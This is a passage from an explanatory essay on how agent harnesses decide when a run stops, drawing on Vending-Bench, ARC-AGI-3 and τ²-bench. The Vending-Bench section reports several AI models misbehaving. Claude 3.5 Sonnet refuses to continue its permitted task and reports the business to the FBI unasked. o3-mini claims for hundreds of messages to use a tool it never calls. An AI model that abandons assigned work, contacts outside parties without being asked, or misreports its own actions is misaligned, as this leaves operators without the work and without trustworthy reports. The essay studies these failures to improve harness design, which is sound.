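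A search agent can search for longer without being more careful. According to *Deep Search with Hierarchical Meta-Cognitive Monitoring Inspired by Cognitive Neuroscience* (2026), search agents often reason too confidently from ambiguous evidence and repeat themselves inefficiently. An agent could do both in one run by settling on an answer after the second search, then running eight more searches that rephrase the same query.

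The harness can change how often the model decides whether to stop. *OpenSaC* lets the model combine searches and filtering steps into one program when it already knows their inputs, so it makes its next decision after a batch of results instead of after each one. This saves model calls and context, but it could also run unnecessary searches, because a batch of ten will run to the end even if the second search finds the answer.

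An outside check like Liu's task contract is hard to write for an open question, because much of the research is working out which figures are required.

### A shop that never closes

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine, with $500 in the bank and a fee of $2 a day. The model finds suppliers through a search engine, orders goods by email and sets prices, while a subagent stocks the machine and collects the cash. Each tool call moves the clock forward by five minutes to five hours, and another tool skips to the next morning. The model has no final answer to give, and its score is the business's net worth at the end.

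Whenever the model replies without calling a tool, the harness sends the same message: "Continue on your mission by using your tools." The run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the business fails to pay its fee for ten days in a row. The paper describes no way for the agent to close the business or end the run.

The limit counts messages instead of simulated days, so an agent that checks everything uses more messages per day and gets fewer days of trading. Nudges and the replies to them also count, so a stuck agent uses up messages while no simulated time passes.

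Each model had five runs, and one person played for five hours through a chat interface:

| | Average net worth | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

In one of the best runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked its average daily sales and worked out that it sold more at weekends, but it sold nothing in another run. On average, every model stopped selling before its run was over.

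Many of the breakdowns began with the same small mistake. On the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email, the model treated the goods as delivered and tried to restock. The goods often arrived later that day, so restocking failed. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the models searched for another explanation.

In Sonnet's shortest run, the model also misread the rules, taking ten days without sales to mean that the business had failed. It announced that the business had closed, then found that the account was still being charged the $2 fee and reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. At message 391 it wrote, "This is my final response", and refused to continue. The harness sent its nudge again. The run lasted almost 700 more messages, during which the model declared the business "metaphysically impossible" and eventually replied with nothing, although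 by its own count it still had $476.

Under the no-tool-call rule, the run would have ended well before the email to the FBI if the model had sent any text without a tool call by then, and at message 391 at the latest. That would have prevented the model's metaphysical messages, but it wouldn't have restocked the machine. An escalation tool might have helped the model restock it, though nobody tested this. The model had already tried to contact a support team and an executive team that didn't exist, and it needed to be told that the delivery was due later that day.

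o3-mini's worst run failed in a more mechanical way. After a similar confusion over a delivery, the model began writing that it would advance to the next day "using the wait_for_next_day tool" without calling the tool. This went on for about 1,300 messages, or roughly 650 nudges. The nudge told it to use its tools, which by its own account it was doing. A message explaining that the last reply contained no tool call, like the format error in mini-SWE-agent, would at least have identified the fault.

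One run recovered because the loop continued after the model had given up. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote at message 245 that the business had failed, and hundreds of messages later it was begging for something to do. It then began narrating its own story in the third person, in which the agent checked its inbox. By message 1,081 it had noticed that the delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to restock. It restocked the machine and made some sales. A harness that ended the run when the model first gave up would have prevented this recovery, but it would also have avoided several hundred unproductive messages.

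Backlund and Petersson considered whether the models stopped selling because they ran out of memory. The harness gave the models only the last 30,000 tokens, with notes and databases for anything older. But Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after that window filled, and across the models there was little correlation (0.167) between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger window. Removing its daily fee didn't increase its sales, and it tended to skip to the next day without doing any business.

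These models came out in 2024 and early 2025, so their breakdowns show what can go wrong in such a loop, but not how a current model would run the shop. *AutoVend* (2026) describes a successor to the test, Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year, and an Arena version in which several agents compete. It adds measures for individual sites, on the grounds that a final result does little to explain why an agent succeeded or failed.

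### The same puzzles with a better memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so the agent has to work out each game's rules and goal by playing. After each action, the harness returns a text version of the screen and the current level, but never the score. When the level changes, the agent can infer that it has met one goal and that the next level has another. The scoring compares the agent's efficiency with that of human players, so aimless moves lower the score.

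In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one, according to the ARC Prize announcement quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The gap of nearly 30 points is a striking case of loop design changing behavior, but the published explanation concerns the record of the conversation rather than the stopping rule.

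OpenAI had identified the cause in July, using an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the official harness at the time. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only past moves and brief notes, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. In the ten-line loop, this corresponds to line 4 saving only part of the output. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

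OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction. Together, the two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut its output tokens to a sixth. OpenAI observed that the model spent less time thinking before each action because it no longer had to reinterpret the game.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, defended its approach. The Decoder reports its reply that the official scores avoid settings specific to one provider so that comparisons are fair. By September it was publishing both kinds of result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares a Standard harness, in which the model chooses notes to carry forward, with a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its reasoning and compacts long conversations:

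| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The reasoning effort setting strongly affected the score with the Standard harness but hardly mattered with the adapter. Even with the Standard harness, more reasoning didn't always help, as no reasoning beat low effort. The difference between the harnesses makes sense if most of the extra effort went into recovering what the model had worked out before. On the games that both harnesses solved, runs with the adapter used 49 percent fewer tokens.

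ARC Prize treats the two scores as measures of different things. The Standard harness tests how well a model performs with the same plain interface as other models, including how well it chooses what to write down. The adapter tests the model with the memory features its developer designed for it, which is closer to how people use it in a product. The adapter's result is more useful to anyone building an agent, and it is a reason to check what the harness discards before concluding that a model can't plan.

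### Who receives the text and who may stop

| Case | Who receives the agent's text | What ends the run | What shows that the goal is met |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench with a customer | The simulated customer | The customer's end marker | The phone in telecom; in airline and retail, records that only the agent can read |
| τ²-bench without a user | Nobody | The agent's stop marker or `done()` call | The phone, which the agent can check |
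| Research agent | The person who asked | The agent's answer, or a limit | Usually nothing |
| Vending-Bench | Nobody; the harness replies with a fixed nudge | 2,000 messages, or ten days of unpaid fees | Nothing, because there is no finished state |
| ARC-AGI-3 | The model itself, through the notes it carries forward | Solving the last level completes a game | The level number |

The same sentence can therefore have different effects in different loops. If the agent writes "I'll look into that now" without calling a tool, a τ²-bench customer will probably thank the agent and wait. A research agent under the no-tool-call rule would deliver that sentence as its answer. In Vending-Bench, the sentence and the nudge that follows it would use up two of the 2,000 messages.

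Taking the decision to stop away from the agent removes one kind of mistake, but the decision still needs a basis. The telecom customer can check a status bar, but the airline customer has only the agent's word, so the agent's judgment still influences when the conversation ends. Vending-Bench stops after a set number of messages, which guarantees an ending whether the agent is having its best month as a manager or has started writing to the FBI.
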